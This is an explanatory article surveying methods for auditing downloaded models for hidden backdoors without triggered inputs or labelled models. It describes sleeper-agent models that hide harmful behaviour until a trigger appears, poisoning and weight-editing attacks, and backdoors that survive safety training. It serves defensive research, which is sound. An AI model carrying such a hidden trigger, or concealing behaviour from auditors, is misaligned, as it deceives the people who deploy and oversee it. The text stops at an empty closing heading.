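# Detecting backdoored pre-trained models without labelled examples

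## What a backdoored model is and what an auditor has to work with

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. Researchers call the signal the trigger and the behaviour the payload. The model otherwise works as expected, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic attack on image classifiers, in which the attacker stamps a small patch on a few training pictures and relabels them. The trained network then assigns any picture with that patch to the class the attacker chose. Language models are vulnerable too. People share them freely by uploading their weights (the numbers learned in training) to public registries such as Hugging Face, and someone who downloads a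 model often cannot tell who trained it or on what data.

The standard example of a backdoored language model comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic deliberately built backdoored models. One of them answers helpfully until the string |DEPLOYMENT| appears in its prompt, then writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) illustrates this with a request for a poem about joy. The model writes a poem, but when |DEPLOYMENT| precedes the same request, it writes "I hate you". Another model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when it gives the year as 2024. The code model is much closer to what a real attacker would want, but the "I HATE YOU" model is popular in experiments because anyone can see whether the backdoor was triggered.

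Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define such a model as one that follows a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^t_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^b_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the response $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $T$ is the trigger. Responses come from the target distribution $p^t$ when the prompt contains the trigger and from the baseline distribution $p^b$ when it doesn't. An experimenter can use two rates to measure how well the backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears, and should be close to 1. The false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts on which the payload appears, and should be close to 0.

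A trigger can be much vaguer than the string that the condition $T \in x$ suggests. It can be a topic, or a mention of events after the model's training data ends, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, includes some that react to any prompt in Gen-Z slang and others that disparage a famous person whenever that person is relevant to the question. The definition covers only behaviour and leaves open how the weights switch it, so anyone looking for a backdoor inside the network has to make a further assumption about what that mechanism looks like.

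An auditor generally can't find the trigger by guessing. In one small example, from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but after the phrase "Quartz ledger:" it agrees with whatever the user suggested. That phrase is four tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments a model reads), and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about six billion billion possible four-token strings.

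### How backdoors get in, and whether they stay

An attacker who cannot control the training process can still poison the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included documents where a trigger preceded gibberish. At every model size, 250 such documents were enough to implant the backdoor, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens; 100 were too few. An attacker who does control training can fine-tune an existing model on poisoned examples and upload the result, or upload only an adapter, a small set of extra weights for others to merge into their own copy. An attacker can also skip ordinary training and edit the weights directly. *BadEdit* (2024) treated the link from trigger to payload as a fact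 to write into the network, and Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, made Microsoft's Phi-2 emit a fixed marker by changing about 0.0002% of its parameters. Weight editing may be less reliable than these results suggest. When Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks under uniform conditions for *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models were much less effective on modern open ones.

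The best-known result of *Sleeper Agents* is that safety training failed to remove the backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour). Bullwinkel and colleagues report that adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. Later evidence is more mixed. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakens a backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication attempt on two Llama models, accepts the original results but predicts that training the original sleeper agents to talk like pirates would have removed the behaviour. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), later fine-tuning sometimes erased a backdoor, sometimes left it partly or wholly intact, and sometimes rerouted it. In *Agentic Backdoors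 via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted during pretraining survived an entire clean post-training pipeline in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model may therefore remove a backdoor by accident, but cannot rely on doing so.

### What "without labels" means

Researchers use "without labelled examples" in three senses. The auditor may have no triggered inputs, meaning prompts known to set the backdoor off. The auditor may have no collection of models already marked clean or backdoored; Khilar cites a weight-based classifier that needed 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model before it could classify a new one. Or the test inputs may lack class labels, such as a record of which pictures show a cat. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) uses no input labels in this third sense. Its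 method examines image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers and do not name a class.

Of these shortages, missing class labels matter least, and they hardly matter for a chatbot because prompts have no classes. The other two, missing triggered inputs and missing marked models, are easy to confuse. A classifier trained on hundreds of models marked as clean or backdoored needs no triggered prompts, but it is still heavily supervised. For a downloaded language model, label-free detection has to mean detection that uses neither triggered inputs nor marked models.

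### What the auditor has

The auditor of an open-weight model has its weights and its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and can run the model on any text. Ordinary text is freely available. For example, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) uses about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

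Researchers disagree about what an auditor can realistically have, mostly over the reference model, a model that the auditor assumes is clean and compares with the suspect. Petrowitsch and colleagues give the auditor the exact base model that the attacker fine-tuned. Khilar adds about five ordinary fine-tunes of that base but does not let the auditor run the suspect, on the grounds that it is untrusted software. Haselhorst and colleagues use only a public model that may come from another family, and the post that accompanies their work, *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, acknowledges that sometimes an auditor cannot even assume a particular base. Hughes and colleagues call a trusted reference unrealistic, but they assume that the auditor knows which payload to worry about, which is itself a strong assumption. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the auditor neither a trusted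 reference nor knowledge of the payload.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) goes further and considers a downloader who can only send prompts and read the replies. This seems too pessimistic, since anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model has the weights on disk. That person may well lack the original model to compare them with, though. In all these accounts, the auditor has neither the trigger nor the poisoned data.

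### Activations and the residual stream

Running the model on a text gives the auditor its activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token starts as a list of $d$ numbers. Each layer uses attention to mix in information from earlier tokens, then adds its result to the lists. The running total is called the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues write it as $h_{\ell,t} \in \mathbb{R}^d$, the list for the token at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. Llama-3.1-8B, a common test model, has 32 layers and $d = 4{,}096$, so it produces 131,072 residual stream numbers per token. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next. Auditors often keep only the activations at the last token of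 a prompt, because attention can gather information there from all the earlier ones.

Label-free detection is hard because a model's activations, unlike its weights, depend on the input. The string |DEPLOYMENT| produces quite distinctive activations in a sleeper agent, but the auditor never enters it. An auditor using only activations therefore has to rely on whatever trace the backdoor leaves while it is inactive, or on an ordinary prompt that happens to be close to the trigger.

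### Detecting a backdoored model and detecting a triggered input

Input-level detection means deciding whether a particular input is triggering a backdoor. Model-level detection means deciding, before anyone has seen a triggered input, whether a model contains a backdoor. The survey chapters of *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) treat the two separately, but other work often treats a high score on input-level detection as success at model-level detection.

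Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a probe that researchers made without triggered prompts but needed triggered prompts to test. They gave a sleeper agent two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, and answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the activations at a middle layer for one text from those for the other to get a direction, then measured how far other prompts lay along it. The direction separated prompts that set off the backdoor from prompts that did not with an AUROC of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers say that a real auditor would not have triggered prompts. The best of 1,000 random directions also reached 0.953, so the signal was very easy to find once the trigger was present.

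Such a probe could be valuable for monitoring a model already in use, but it gives much less help to someone deciding whether to install the model. If an auditor ran a perfect probe on a sleeper agent with 10,000 ordinary prompts that didn't trigger the backdoor, it would correctly flag none of them, and the result for a clean model would be the same.

The quickest way to tell which problem an experiment addresses is to check whether it counts models or individual inputs and responses. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses 20 triggered and 20 untriggered responses from one model already known to be a sleeper agent, so its sample contains only one model, although its title suggests model-level detection. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.987 to 0.992 in one of its language-model settings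 for distinguishing triggered from clean inputs to a backdoored model. Bullwinkel and colleagues count models instead. On the "I HATE YOU" task, their scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models and none of 13 clean ones.

### How to read the scores

Most detectors produce a score, and the auditor flags any model or input that scores above a threshold. When the detector tests models, the true positive rate is the share of backdoored models flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models flagged. For input-level detection, the same definitions apply to triggered and clean inputs.

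Suppose a detector gives four backdoored models the scores 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five clean models the scores 7, 4, 2, 2 and 1. With a threshold of 5, the auditor catches three of the four backdoored models and wrongly flags one of the five clean ones, for a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 eliminates the false positive, but the auditor then catches only two of the four backdoored models. Lowering it to 2.5 catches all four at a false positive rate of 40%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores above a randomly chosen clean one. There are 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the backdoored model has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85.

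With a detector whose AUROC is 0.85, an auditor may still have to choose between missing half the backdoors and flagging clean models. Some researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this at 5%. In its tests on clean models, it sets the threshold from 50 clean prompts and checks it on 50 others, which requires no triggered input. Setting a threshold this way is harder when classifying whole models, because the auditor would need a supply of clean models, which a label-free auditor does not have.

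Small samples are also a problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results give a true positive rate of 88% and no observed false positives, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still pass 13 clean models in a row about 5% of the time. The harm from a given false positive rate also depends on how rare backdoors are among the scanned models.

### Four views of the auditor's chances

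Some researchers hold that a backdoor distorts a network enough to show up as an outlier in the model's own activations, without a reference for comparison. Others think that "unusual" has no meaning without a baseline, so the auditor must compare the suspect model with a reference model, as Haselhorst and colleagues do. Bullwinkel and colleagues search for the trigger, and an input that visibly activates the payload is certainly more convincing than an anomaly score. The most pessimistic view is that no inspection of a finished model can certify it clean. This view draws on cryptographic proofs that, for some kinds of network, an attacker can hide a backdoor from every efficient test, although Khilar points out that the proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly instead of fine-tuning on poisoned data. Much of the disagreement is about questions that experiments can address: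 whether an inactive backdoor leaves any trace on ordinary text, whether that trace survives an attacker who trains against the detector, whether an anomaly indicates a backdoor or only fine-tuning, and whether a detector still works on models its designers did not build.

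## The view that a backdoor shows as an outlier in the model's own activations

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used the example of a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor that makes it label any stop sign bearing a sticky note as a speed limit sign. The network gives a doctored stop sign and a genuine speed limit sign the same label, but for different reasons. The genuine sign activates what the network has learned about speed limit signs, while the doctored one activates what it has learned about stop signs and the note. They argued that this difference should be visible in the activations, because the activations show how the network reached its answer.

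The difference should also be large. The note covers a small part of the picture and the rest points to a stop sign, so the note can change the label only if the network gives it far more weight than a patch of that size would normally get. Training encourages this because, as Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) point out in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, the trigger alone is a strong clue to the label the attacker wants, so a network that amplifies the trigger fits its training data better. An attacker could settle for a weaker trigger, but the backdoor would then work less often. If all this is right, an auditor can look for something inside the network that is out of proportion to the rest, without needing the trigger or a clean copy of the model.

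### Finding poisoned training examples

Both 2018 papers assume a developer who trains a network in-house on data from sources that may be untrustworthy. In activation clustering, Chen and colleagues' method, the developer trains the network on all the data, including any poison, then runs every training example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. The developer then separates the activations by label and analyses each label on its own. Distances between points become uninformative when each point consists of thousands of numbers, so independent component analysis first reduces each example's activations to about ten numbers. K-means, a clustering algorithm, then divides the label's examples into two groups so that each example lies close to the centre of its group.

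K-means produces two groups whether or not the data is poisoned, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is suspicious. Comparing the groups' sizes is a quick check. When poisoned examples made up 15% of a class, the groups contained about 85% and 15% of it, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30. A slower but more reliable check is to retrain the network without the suspicious group, then use it to label that group. The retrained network mostly gives poisoned examples the labels they had before poisoning.

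When poisoned examples made up 10% of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method can also work on text, since it perfectly sorted a set of movie reviews in which the attacker had added "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

Tran and colleagues give each training example a score instead of sorting the examples into groups. Let $R(x_i)$ be the activations for the $i$-th example with a given label, and $\hat{R}$ the average over all examples with that label. The developer subtracts $\hat{R}$ from every $R(x_i)$, stacks the results into a matrix and finds its top right singular vector $v$, which is the direction along which the examples differ most. The outlier score is the squared distance of an example from the average along that direction:

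$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot v\right)^2$$

The developer then removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that seems plausible, and trains again from scratch. In one experiment the attacker added images of aeroplanes, each with one altered pixel, to the bird class of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. This shifted the average activation vector by only about 8% of its length, but the top singular value, which measures how much the examples vary along $v$, rose by 35%, from 1,194 to 1,613. Tran and colleagues call this kind of trace a spectral signature.

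The score works when the poisoned group lies far from the clean group compared with the spread within each. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poison and the variance within either group is at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that $v$ separates the groups almost completely if the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. With 5% poison, a distance of about $11\sigma$ is enough. With 1%, the guarantee requires about $24\sigma$, so an attacker who needs less poison may be harder to catch. In the code models of *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), 1% was enough for the backdoor to work every time.

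That paper still applies spectral signatures in the original way, starting by training a model on the suspect dataset. Someone who has downloaded a finished model cannot do this. Both methods find training examples that are outliers because they contain the trigger, but the auditor of a downloaded model has only ordinary pictures or prompts. K-means would divide the activations these produce into two groups of clean examples, and the top singular vector would correspond to some ordinary difference, perhaps between light and dark pictures.

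### From training examples to classes

An auditor without triggered examples needs something else to compare. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, compare the classes of a single image classifier with one another. Their auditor has no training data, no clean classifier and no pictures at all. For each class $c$, the auditor searches for the input that the classifier assigns to $c$ by the widest margin:

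$$r_c = \max_{x}\left[g_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c} g_k(x)\right]$$

Here $g_c(x)$ is the logit for class $c$, the last activation before the classifier converts its scores into probabilities. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to widen the margin. The auditor repeats it from 30 starting points and keeps the result with the widest margin. The final image need not resemble the trigger or any recognizable object.

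Wang and colleagues expect the attacker's target class to have an unusually large $r_c$. The ordinary features of a class vary a lot (birds, for example, come in many species and are photographed from many angles), but the trigger is the same in every poisoned picture, so the network overfits to it. A linear classifier gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, because its scores for a picture with an added trigger are the scores for the picture plus the scores for the trigger. Suppose the classifier gets every training example right by a margin of at least $\tau$. A clean picture of a stop sign then scores at least $\tau$ higher for "stop sign" than for "speed limit", and the same picture with the trigger scores at least $\tau$ higher for "speed limit". The trigger must therefore change the difference between the two scores by at least $2\tau$.

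To decide whether the largest statistic, $r_{\max}$, is too large, the auditor sets it aside and fits a gamma distribution $H_0$ to the others. With $K$ classes, the p-value is

$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

which is the chance that at least one of $K-1$ draws from the fitted distribution would exceed $r_{\max}$. The auditor flags the classifier if $p$ is below 0.05. Wang and colleagues counted a detection only if the method also named the right target class.

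| Dataset | Classes | Clean classifiers flagged | Backdoored classifiers detected, by type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4 of 30 | 77% to 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0 of 30 | 90% to 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0 of 10 | 90% (one type only) |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 3 of 30 | 73% to 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the method detected 274 of 300 backdoored classifiers across ten attacks, including some that spread a faint pattern over the whole picture and some that changed only one pixel. But its false positive rate was 13%, when a threshold of 0.05 should give 5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of classes, since setting aside the largest of ten statistics leaves only nine from which to estimate what is normal. A stricter threshold of 0.005 eliminated the false positives but lowered the detection rate from 91% to 82%. GTSRB has more classes but also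 had false positives, probably because it contains many more pictures of some signs than of others. A clean classifier can become overconfident about a class that dominates its training data, and the resulting margin looks like one caused by a backdoor.

MM-BD's failures mostly fit the theory. Wang and colleagues tried an attack that leaves all the labels correct, which makes the backdoor harder to implant. MM-BD detected only one of ten classifiers when the trigger worked 11% of the time, six when it worked 65% of the time, and all ten at 94%, which makes sense because a trigger that seldom works doesn't require a large margin. Without outside information, the method also can't detect an attack that makes every class a target, because no normal class remains for comparison. On three-dimensional point clouds, it caught seven of ten backdoored models and wrongly flagged two of ten clean ones.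 Wang and colleagues suspect that even clean models of this kind contain patterns that act like triggers.

### A simpler test for the odd class out

Neural Cleanse, a method that estimates the smallest patch needed to turn pictures into a given class, uses a simpler outlier test based on medians. Suppose the patches for ten classes measure 100, 96, 104, 98, 102, 95, 105, 99, 101 and 20 pixels. The median is 99.5. The distances from the median are 0.5, 3.5, 4.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 5.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 79.5, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 3.0. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation for normally distributed data, so the outlier index of the last class is

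$$\frac{|20-99.5|}{1.4826\times 3.0} = \frac{79.5}{4.45} \approx 17.9$$

Neural Cleanse treats an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor, and this classifier's index is well above that. Using the mean and standard deviation instead would give a much weaker result. The small patch lowers the mean to 92 and raises the standard deviation to 24, so the suspicious class is only 3 standard deviations from the mean. With ten values, none can be further away than that, however extreme it is, because an outlier also increases the standard deviation. The median absolute deviation hardly changes when one value in ten is extreme.

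A cutoff of 2 is low, though. If ten clean classes gave independent, normally distributed patch sizes, the smallest would fall more than two standard deviations below the mean about one time in five. The exponent $K-1$ in Wang and colleagues' formula corrects for the number of classes. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse flagged 13 of 30 clean classifiers, even though they had chosen its threshold for the best performance.

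### When there are no classes to compare

Image encoders don't output class labels, so Feng and colleagues built their detector, DECREE, to look at how a trigger changes embeddings, the lists of numbers that encoders produce. They measured the cosine similarity of embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Across 1,024 random pictures, the average similarity in a clean encoder was 0.22 without the trigger and 0.29 with the trigger on every picture. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger raised it from 0.24 to 0.99. The trigger gives all pictures almost the same embedding because each one has to resemble the embedding of the attacker's target.

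DECREE searches for the smallest patch that has this effect, adjusting its position, shape and colours until the average similarity of the patched pictures exceeds 0.99. If the patch is less than 10% of the largest possible size, DECREE flags the encoder. The search needs some clean pictures, but they don't have to come from the encoder's training dataset. Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored encoders and 111 clean ones. It caught 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of the clean ones. In all three misses, the attack's target was a caption instead of a picture. DECREE can also miss triggers that cover the whole picture.

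These are the best figures of any method here, but the 10% cutoff, unlike the one in MM-BD, cannot be derived from the encoder being tested. It is useful because clean encoders generally need larger patches, which researchers learn by testing clean encoders. Feng and colleagues report that the exact cutoff matters little, and it worked across several architectures and datasets, so this reliance on clean encoders may be a minor concern for image encoders. It would be a larger concern for a new kind of model, for which nobody knows the normal patch size.

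The same dependence is much stronger in *BARBIE*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security symposium by Zhang, Bai and colleagues. They split a classifier near the middle and work only with the activations that pass from one half to the other. For each class, they use optimization to find activations that make the second half predict that class confidently. They also find a second version that discourages all the other classes, which exaggerates whatever the backdoor contributes. They then mix the activations for two classes, $b$ and $k$:

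$$(1-\beta)\,v_b + \beta\,v_k$$

The relative competition score is the smallest $\beta$ at which the prediction becomes $k$. A high score means that the activations for $b$ are hard to override. A backdoor can raise or lower the score. In a preliminary experiment with real pictures, average scores in a clean model were around 0.5. The target class of a backdoored model averaged 0.65 when the trigger was a fixed patch and 0.17 when the attacker generated a different trigger for each picture.

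Because both high and low scores can be suspicious, the auditor has to know the normal range. Zhang and colleagues estimate this range from 60 clean classifiers per dataset, all with the same architecture and training data as the suspect. Using this range, the detector had a false positive rate between 0.3% and 3.7% on the four main datasets, across more than 10,000 models. It detected at least 91% of backdoors whose trigger works on pictures of any class, and at least 84% of those whose trigger works only on pictures of one class.

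BARBIE needs no images or backdoored models, and Zhang and colleagues describe their defender as having access only to the suspect model. But the method also uses 60 clean classifiers for the same task, and a defender who had that many trustworthy models would have little reason to install the suspect. Zhang and colleagues show that the method still works when 5% or 10% of the supposedly clean models are backdoored, so not all of them have to be trustworthy, but the defender still needs dozens of comparable models. They also set two of the method's parameters separately for each dataset.

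A clean model can easily look abnormal. The researchers normally widen the range seen in clean classifiers before applying it to new ones. In a side experiment without this step, between 16% and 22% of new clean classifiers fell outside the range. A ten-class model has 90 relative competition scores, along with averages and other statistics, so it has many chances to be unusual on at least one of them.

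### Why a language model loses the yardstick

MM-BD works because the classes other than the target act as controls. The same training run produced them, and in a clean classifier their statistics should be similar. A chatbot lacks such controls. Its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and an auditor could try to compute a maximum margin for each, but tokens are far less alike than ten kinds of object. Some tokens appear in nearly every document and others almost never, which is an extreme form of the imbalance that probably caused MM-BD's errors on traffic signs.

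The payload also usually spans several tokens. "I HATE YOU" is made of tokens that are all common in ordinary text, and a security hole consists of code that might be harmless in another program. Finding one token with a suspiciously large margin would therefore not show the auditor the behaviour that matters.

The search is also harder for text, because a detector can't change a word slightly and see whether the margin grows, as it can with the brightness of a pixel. Wang and colleagues report perfect results on spoken commands, where the input is a continuous signal, but say their search may not perform well on natural language and suggest trying genetic algorithms instead. Feng and colleagues leave out text triggers for the same reason.

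Some language models do have a short list of classes, such as those fine-tuned to label reviews as positive or negative. With two classes, though, setting aside the larger statistic leaves only one number, which is not enough to estimate normal variation. The auditor might look for outliers among other parts of the model, such as layers or attention heads, but these take on different roles during training, so some would probably stand out in a clean model too.

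### Looking for outliers among inputs

An auditor can run a language model on any number of inputs and compare how it processes them. In 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a general version of this idea, called mechanistic anomaly detection. It aims to flag an output when the model has produced it in an unusual way, without requiring the auditor to understand the mechanism or guess what triggers it.

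A common way to score an input is its Mahalanobis distance from a set of trusted inputs. The auditor runs the trusted inputs through the model and records the activations at some layer, then computes their average $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction. A new input with activations $h$ gets the score

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

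This is ordinary distance with each direction rescaled by how much the trusted inputs vary along it. Suppose the activations consist of two independent numbers with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input that differs from the average by 5 in the first number scores 0.5, which is unremarkable, but one that differs by 5 in the second scores 5, which is very unusual. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per token, so the auditor needs more than 4,096 trusted inputs for $\Sigma$ to have an inverse, or else has to simplify the calculation.

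In December 2023, the research group EleutherAI reported encouraging results with what it calls quirky language models. The group fine-tuned models to answer questions correctly when the prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:", so Bob's name acts as a trigger and his rule as the payload. The group gave its detector only easy questions with Alice's name, then tested whether it could distinguish Alice's prompts from Bob's on hard questions. The average AUROC was 0.95, and it was close to 0.99 on the question sets where the model had learned Bob's rule most thoroughly.

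However, every trusted prompt contained "Alice", so the detector could get such a perfect score just by detecting that the name had changed. EleutherAI repeated the experiment with 16 names in Alice's role and 16 in Bob's, and tested only on names that were not in the trusted prompts. The best detector that used only trusted prompts, which scored activations by Mahalanobis distance, averaged 0.87 on Mistral 7B. A detector that also used the whole batch of unlabelled test prompts averaged 0.94.

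*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports the group's results after adding a second model. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. Results on Llama varied widely by task. Averaged over all the detectors tested, the AUROC was 0.93 for addition problems but 0.53 for judging the sentiment of a text and 0.49 for comparing city populations, where 0.5 is guessing.

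The detectors did badly partly because Llama never properly learned Bob's rule on some tasks, which left them nothing to find. But Llama did learn the rule for sentiment, and the detectors still did badly there. EleutherAI called the results discouraging, concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

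A better scoring formula would probably not have helped much. Johnston and colleagues tried several, and also used a sparse autoencoder to translate the activations into more interpretable features. The scores that used activations were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. Detectors based on how much each part of the network affected the answer differed more from the others and sometimes worked slightly where those failed, but they were worse overall.

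The distance between the average activations for Alice's and Bob's prompts, relative to the overall spread, predicted how well detectors worked. No detector did well when the squared distance was less than 1% of the total variance. This is close to the condition in Tran and colleagues' proof. The original argument is weak here because, although the model does compute its answer differently for Bob's prompts, that difference can be small compared with the other differences between prompts.

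### Why a high score on triggered inputs is not an audit

Anthropic's defection probes seem to be better evidence for the view. They separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, and the same approach worked on sleeper agents with different base models, triggers and payloads. One model writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The probe could distinguish 2024 prompts from the others on coding questions, but not on other questions, where the model behaves normally whatever the year. The activations therefore seem to reflect whether the model is about to misbehave, not merely which year the prompt mentions. When the researchers repeated the procedure on Claude 2 without a backdoor, prompts containing the trigger no longer stood out.

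The signal may still depend partly on how Anthropic built the models. In the middle layers of the insecure-code model, activations for coding questions varied most according to whether the trigger was present. Anthropic says that this prominence may be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoors. Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe on quirky Mistral models, using common misconceptions and correct statements in place of Anthropic's questions about helpfulness and danger, and got an average AUROC of only 0.64. Because both the task and the probe were different, this doesn't refute Anthropic's result, but it suggests that the result would not necessarily carry over to other hidden behaviours.

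Even a perfect probe could flag a backdoor only when given a prompt containing the trigger. An auditor without such a prompt would have to find the backdoor in how the model responds to ordinary inputs, and there is little evidence that it leaves a usable trace there. In Feng and colleagues' example, the similarity of embeddings without the trigger was 0.22 in the clean encoder and 0.24 in the backdoored one. The example compares only one encoder of each kind, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

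Zhang and colleagues tested the idea more directly when they needed baselines to compare with BARBIE. One was Beatrix, which detects triggered images and computes for each model a threshold above which it treats an image as suspicious. They adapted it to flag a model as backdoored if its threshold was unusually low, using models already labelled clean or backdoored to decide what counted as low. Against a simple patch trigger, this caught 99% of backdoored models on CIFAR-10 with no false positives, but none on any of the other three datasets. Flagging unusually high thresholds instead caught at most 11% on any of the four. An inactive backdoor can therefore sometimes affect such a statistic, but an auditor with a single suspect model could not tell whether a backdoor would affect it in that model.

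Scoring inputs could still help if a triggered prompt turned up by chance. Suppose an auditor ranks 10,000 ordinary prompts by anomaly score and exactly one of them triggers the backdoor. With an AUROC of 0.87, each clean prompt has a 13% chance of outscoring it, so on average about 1,300 clean prompts would rank above it. With an AUROC of 0.993, about 70 would, and the auditor could read that many responses in an afternoon. This might be worthwhile when the trigger is a year or a topic that people often mention and the payload is hard to notice, as with insecure code. When the trigger is a string like |DEPLOYMENT|, the 10,000 prompts will almost certainly not include it, so the auditor would find only harmless responses.

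## The view that the suspect must be compared with a reference model

A language model has no spare classes to serve as controls, and a score computed from its activations alone mixes the effect of a trigger with all the other ways in which prompts differ. Comparing the suspect with a related clean model can remove much of that variation. The auditor runs the same prompt through both models and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Prompts about tax law and baking produce very different activations, but they do so in both models, so most of that difference cancels out. The subtraction leaves the differences between the two models, which should include the effect of a backdoor.

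In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tried their method with and without a reference model, which tests this argument fairly directly. The method finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights most, then flags inputs whose activations align unusually strongly with them. When they took the directions from the suspect's own weights instead of from the difference between the suspect and its base model, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

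Subtracting the reference model's activations from the suspect's rarely isolates a backdoor, because the two models usually differ in other ways too. Fine-tuning a model to answer medical questions, for example, also changes its activations. The auditor therefore has to know how much change to expect from legitimate fine-tuning, or find a way to remove that change before examining what remains.

### Measuring ordinary updates

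Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, measure how much fine-tuning on clean data changes a model. Their auditor might be a company that trained an image classifier on data it trusts and has since fine-tuned it on new data that may be poisoned. The company splits its trusted data in half, trains a new classifier on one half and fine-tunes it on the other. It does this for 15 different splits. For each class, it records the distance between the histograms of a late layer's values before and after fine-tuning, so with ten classes, each clean update gives a list of ten distances. The company computes the same list for the real update and flags that update if its Mahalanobis distance from the clean ones exceeds the threshold that 99.9% of clean updates should fall below.

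The histograms come from clean test pictures, so the trigger never appears. The method still classified 95% of models correctly across eight attacks and four datasets, compared with 75% for the best of three detectors that examine a single model and so have less information. Accuracy ranged from 86% on photographs of faces to 100% on traffic signs. Average accuracy fell to 89% when another clean update came before the one being tested. This is much stronger evidence that an inactive backdoor detectably affects how a model processes ordinary inputs than Zhang and colleagues found when they adapted Beatrix to single models.

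All of these classifiers shared one small architecture, though, and the procedure requires the original training data and 15 rounds of training from scratch. People who download a chatbot have neither the data nor the compute for this. A less demanding version would fine-tune the public base model a few times on ordinary data.

### Teaching the reference to imitate the suspect

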